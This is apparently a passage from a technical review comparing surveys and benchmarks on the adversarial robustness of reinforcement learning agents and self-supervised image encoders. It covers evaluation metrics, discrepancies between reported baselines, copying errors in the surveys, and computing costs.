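| Behzadan and Munir, 2018 | Unexplained causes of vulnerability; attacks on the true state and on motors; theft of trained agents; badly specified rewards; secure exploration; correcting corrupted behaviour during learning; security of off-switches and similar mechanisms; parallels with psychology |
| Ilahi and colleagues, 2020 | Defences that stop only the attacks they were built for; learning several tasks at once; measures of robustness; standards for designing rewards; cost of combining defences; theft of trained agents; explainability; transfer between tasks |
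| Schott and colleagues, 2024 | Instability when agent and attacker learn together; explainability; human feedback; uses and weaknesses of language models |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Unseen attacks; computing cost; complex environments; opaque decisions; lack of common evaluation standards; hardware security |

The 2018 list mostly covers unexplored attacks and questions, including whether very negative rewards could give an agent something like post-traumatic stress disorder. By 2025 the main concern was that existing defences were weak. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training often fails against attacks the agent has not seen, and that many defences work only in controlled experiments. They add that a small embedded computer may be too slow to check each observation before the agent has to act.

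Explainability is missing from the 2018 list but appears in all three later ones. The complaint about evaluation is older than it looks from the table, because Behzadan and Munir had already written that inconsistent metrics made results hard to compare. An item missing from a later list hasn't necessarily been solved. Schott and colleagues wrote mainly about adversarial training, which probably explains why they list unstable training first and leave out the theft of agents.

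### Reading the surveys

Surveys are a good record of what researchers have tried, but their summaries are less reliable. Hopper and Pong were the most common tasks in the table of defences by Ilahi and colleagues, used in ten and nine of its 34 entries. Ilahi and colleagues write that very few defences exist for agents that do not observe images, but the observation in Hopper, used in those ten entries, is a list of 11 numbers. They also write that most defences work only against particular attacks, yet 13 of the entries are labelled "Generic Adversarial Attacks".

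Some mistakes in the surveys come from reading too quickly. Wu and colleagues list Data-centric Robust Learning as a defence for agents, although its developers tested it on CIFAR-10 and other image-classification datasets. They may have included it because its abbreviation, DRL, is also the usual one for deep reinforcement learning. All three later surveys list policy distillation as an application of defensive distillation, so a claim that appears in several surveys may still rest on a single misreading.

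### The equivalent list for encoders

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) lists comparable questions for encoders trained without labels: which training tasks and image alterations produce the most robust encoders, whether the architecture matters, and whether longer training, which improves ordinary performance, makes encoders easier to attack. The first question is hard to answer because most researchers who propose a new training method publish no results under attack. Lei and colleagues add that existing defences gain robustness only by giving up some ability to generalise, a loss that the defence they introduce is meant to avoid.

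Researchers in both fields lack common tests and worry about how much computation is needed. "Generalisation" usually refers to new attacks or environments for agents, and to new downstream tasks for encoders. Unstable joint training is a greater concern for agents, because an attacker who changes an agent's behaviour also changes the data the agent learns from.

### Tests that agents usually face

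Most of the agent experiments use one of two groups of tasks, a few Atari games or a few simulated robots:

| Researchers | Tasks | Budget | Attacks | Basis of each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues (2019) | Freeway, Bank Heist, Pong, Boxing, Road Runner | About 1/255 | PGD, up to 50 steps | 15 games with one saved network |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist, Road Runner | 1/255 | PGD, up to 50 steps | 50 games |
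| Qu and colleagues (2020) | Freeway, Bank Heist, Pong, Boxing, Road Runner | Up to 3/255 | PGD, up to 50 steps; FGSM; few-pixel attack | 50 games |
| Zhang and colleagues (2021) | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | Varies by robot | Six types, including learned adversaries | Median of 21 trained agents |
| Nakanishi and colleagues (2025) | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | Varies by robot | Noise, gradient attacks, robust Sarsa, four learned adversaries | 20 episodes with a median agent |

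Playing more games with one network gives a more precise estimate of its average score, but does not show whether a second training run would produce a similar agent. The robot experiments are stronger on this point, and they also use learned adversaries, which most early Atari experiments lack.

Attacks with the same name can also differ. Fischer and colleagues and Qu and colleagues use PGD steps that add up to exactly the perturbation budget. In a test of encoders described below, the attacker takes 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. These steps add up to five times the budget, so the search can change direction along the way.

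### One game, two baselines

An undefended DQN scored 222 in Bank Heist when Fischer and colleagues trained it, and 1,308 when Zhang and colleagues did. To allow for such differences, Qu and colleagues proposed reporting the attacked score as a percentage of the unattacked one, alongside the raw scores. Another measure, adversarial regret, which Ilahi and colleagues describe, is the number of points an attack removes. The two measures rank the Bank Heist agents very differently:

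| Agent | No attack | Attacked | Percentage kept | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, Fischer and colleagues | 222 | 3 | 1.5% | 219 |
| Robust Student-DQN, Fischer and colleagues | 113 | 121 | 108% | −9 |
| Undefended, Zhang and colleagues | 1,308 | 56 | 4.3% | 1,252 |
| Smoothness penalty with PGD, Zhang and colleagues | 1,245 | 1,006 | 81% | 239 |

Robust Student-DQN keeps the largest percentage of its score under attack of the four agents, but it scores only about an eighth as much under attack as the agent with the smoothness penalty. That agent loses slightly more points than the undefended DQN of Fischer and colleagues, which had only 222 points to lose. An agent that ignored the screen would look robust by both measures because it would keep about 100% of its score. The measures are therefore informative only alongside the raw scores and those of a competent undefended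 agent.

The 108% may also be due to how many good games happened to be in the sample. Fischer and colleagues explain that their agents usually learned only the first level of Bank Heist, so a good game tended to be followed by one with a score near zero. The average over 15 games would be about 14% higher with eight good games than with seven.

Percentages are even less suitable for Pong, where scores can be negative. Qu and colleagues report −100% for an ordinary agent that fell from 21 to −21, and −207.9% for an adversarially trained one that fell from 10.1 to −21. The second agent looks twice as bad because its original score was lower, although both lost every point under attack. Adding 21 to every score before dividing the attacked score by the original would give both agents 0%.

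Copying errors also make the comparison worse. Besides the two scores already mentioned, Qu and colleagues list the score of Zhang and colleagues' undefended DQN under attack in Bank Heist as 564, but the original figure is 56. This looks like a misplaced decimal point, and it makes the undefended agent appear to keep 43.1% of its score instead of 4.3%.

It is unclear why the two baselines differ. Fischer and colleagues trained for only 4 million frames, but Qu and colleagues trained for the same number, and their undefended Bank Heist teacher scored about as high as its student, which scored 1,617. The algorithms and settings differed, and the groups may also have counted frames differently.

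### Testing one encoder on several tasks

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tried to establish a broader test for encoders in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*. They froze the public encoders DINO and DINOv2 and trained one linear layer for each task. Besides classification, they tested segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class, and depth estimation, which predicts how far each pixel is from the camera. They also fine-tuned a DINO encoder with DeACL, the defence that trains a student to match a frozen teacher.

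Each encoder faced two kinds of white-box attack, both with a budget of 8/255. The embedding attack moves the embedding as far as possible. The task attack raises the loss of the whole system, including the linear layer. Segmentation scores measure the overlap with the correct regions, and 1 is perfect:

| Task | DINO, no attack | DINO, task attack | DeACL, no attack | DeACL, embedding attack | DeACL, task attack |
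|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94% | 0% | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 76% | 0% | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL-10, accuracy | 98% | 0% | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| Street scenes, segmentation | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| PASCAL VOC photographs, segmentation | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Indoor scenes, depth error (lower is better) | 0.61 | 1.79 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

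DeACL would seem successful on almost every task if it were tested only with the embedding attack. The task attack can use the linear layer's weights to find a smaller movement of the embedding that does more harm. Similarly, agents with a smoothness penalty did well against the MAD attack because they had trained against the same quantity that the attack targets.

Distillation gave the original DINO encoder no visible protection against task attacks, which reduced its accuracy to 0% on all three classification datasets. DINO trains a student network to match the soft outputs of a teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's own. Its developers did not intend this as a defence.

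### Why the DeACL results disagree

DeACL's developers had reported 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget, compared with 2% here. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the difference to the training images, since the earlier encoder was trained and tested on CIFAR-10, while theirs was trained on ImageNet. Their best result under a task attack supports this explanation, because it was on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. Similarly, Nern and colleagues had found that an ImageNet encoder resisted attacks on photographs of scenes much better than on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

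However, Kowalczuk and colleagues also used a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-18, trained it against perturbations of up to 4/255 but tested it at 8/255, and used no weight decay. DeACL's developers had found that reducing the weight decay alone lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about ten points. Kowalczuk and colleagues also say they computed the training perturbations on the original encoder, whereas DeACL computes them on the student as it learns. If their code follows that description, the student learned to resist only attacks transferred from another network. The benchmark shows that this encoder is fragile, but it is weaker evidence that DeACL fails on large images in general.

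The choice of tasks also limits what researchers can compare. Kowalczuk and colleagues left out SimCLR and SimSiam because neither gave good enough segmentation or depth estimates even without an attack. The original DeACL teacher was trained with SimCLR, so researchers cannot use the benchmark to retest that encoder on the new tasks.

Every result in the benchmark comes from a frozen encoder with a linear layer. Many users instead fine-tune the whole encoder, which can change how defences compare. For example, adversarial fine-tuning with labels closed most of the gap between RoCL and DeACL. The term "full fine-tuning" is also ambiguous. Kowalczuk and colleagues use it for DeACL's adversarial training, which is meant to add robustness, but downstream fine-tuning on clean images may reduce robustness or remove it.

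### Common test suites for agents

Researchers who study image classifiers can use RobustBench, a public collection of trained models with standard evaluations. According to Schott and colleagues, it does not cover reinforcement learning agents, and the main attack libraries need adapting to work with them.

Schott and colleagues describe two newer benchmark suites for agents. The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) uses simulated robots and mainly changes the environment's dynamics, so it does not cover most defences against false observations. Robust-Gymnasium covers disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and dynamics. Schott and colleagues consider both suites promising but immature, with few users so far, and do not use either to rank defences.

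A widely used suite with shared environments and undefended agents would remove the Bank Heist discrepancy, but a fixed list of disturbances cannot replace an attacker who trains against the particular agent. AttackBench, a benchmark of attacks on classifiers, limits every attack to the same amount of computation. A version for agents could do the same and also set how many episodes the attacker may play against the target.

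### Reported computing costs

Researchers report costs in units that are hard to convert:

| Researchers | What they trained | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | One Atari agent, 4 million frames | 4 to 30 hours on an Nvidia 1080 Ti |
| Qu and colleagues | One undefended Atari teacher, 4 million frames | 12 to 40 hours on an Nvidia 2080 Ti |
| Goldblum and colleagues | A small CIFAR-10 student | About 41 hours with perturbed images, 5 without |
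| Addepalli and colleagues | An encoder with DeACL | Equivalent of 1,700 passes through the data |
| Nakanishi and colleagues | A HalfCheetah agent | 1 million steps with VALT, 10 million with ATLA |
| Tseng and colleagues | Nine rounds of adversarial training for KataGo | About 6,600 days on one V100 |

A comparison of training times can also leave out the longest step. Over 100 passes through the data, Qu and colleagues' method would save about 38 minutes compared with adversarial training, but training the teacher took at least 12 hours. The method therefore saves time mainly for someone who already has a trained agent to protect.

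Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned their encoder for 100 passes through the data, but nearly all the gain in robustness against the embedding attack came in the first ten, so stopping early would have saved most of the computation. They do not report how many hours the training took.

Computing demands also limit the quality of the evidence. Fischer and colleagues adjusted their settings by hand because an automatic search would have taken too much computation. Zhang and colleagues later trained 21 agents for each robot. Doing the same for each of the five games Fischer and colleagues used would take 105 runs for a single training method. At 4 to 30 hours per run, that is 18 to 131 days on one graphics card.
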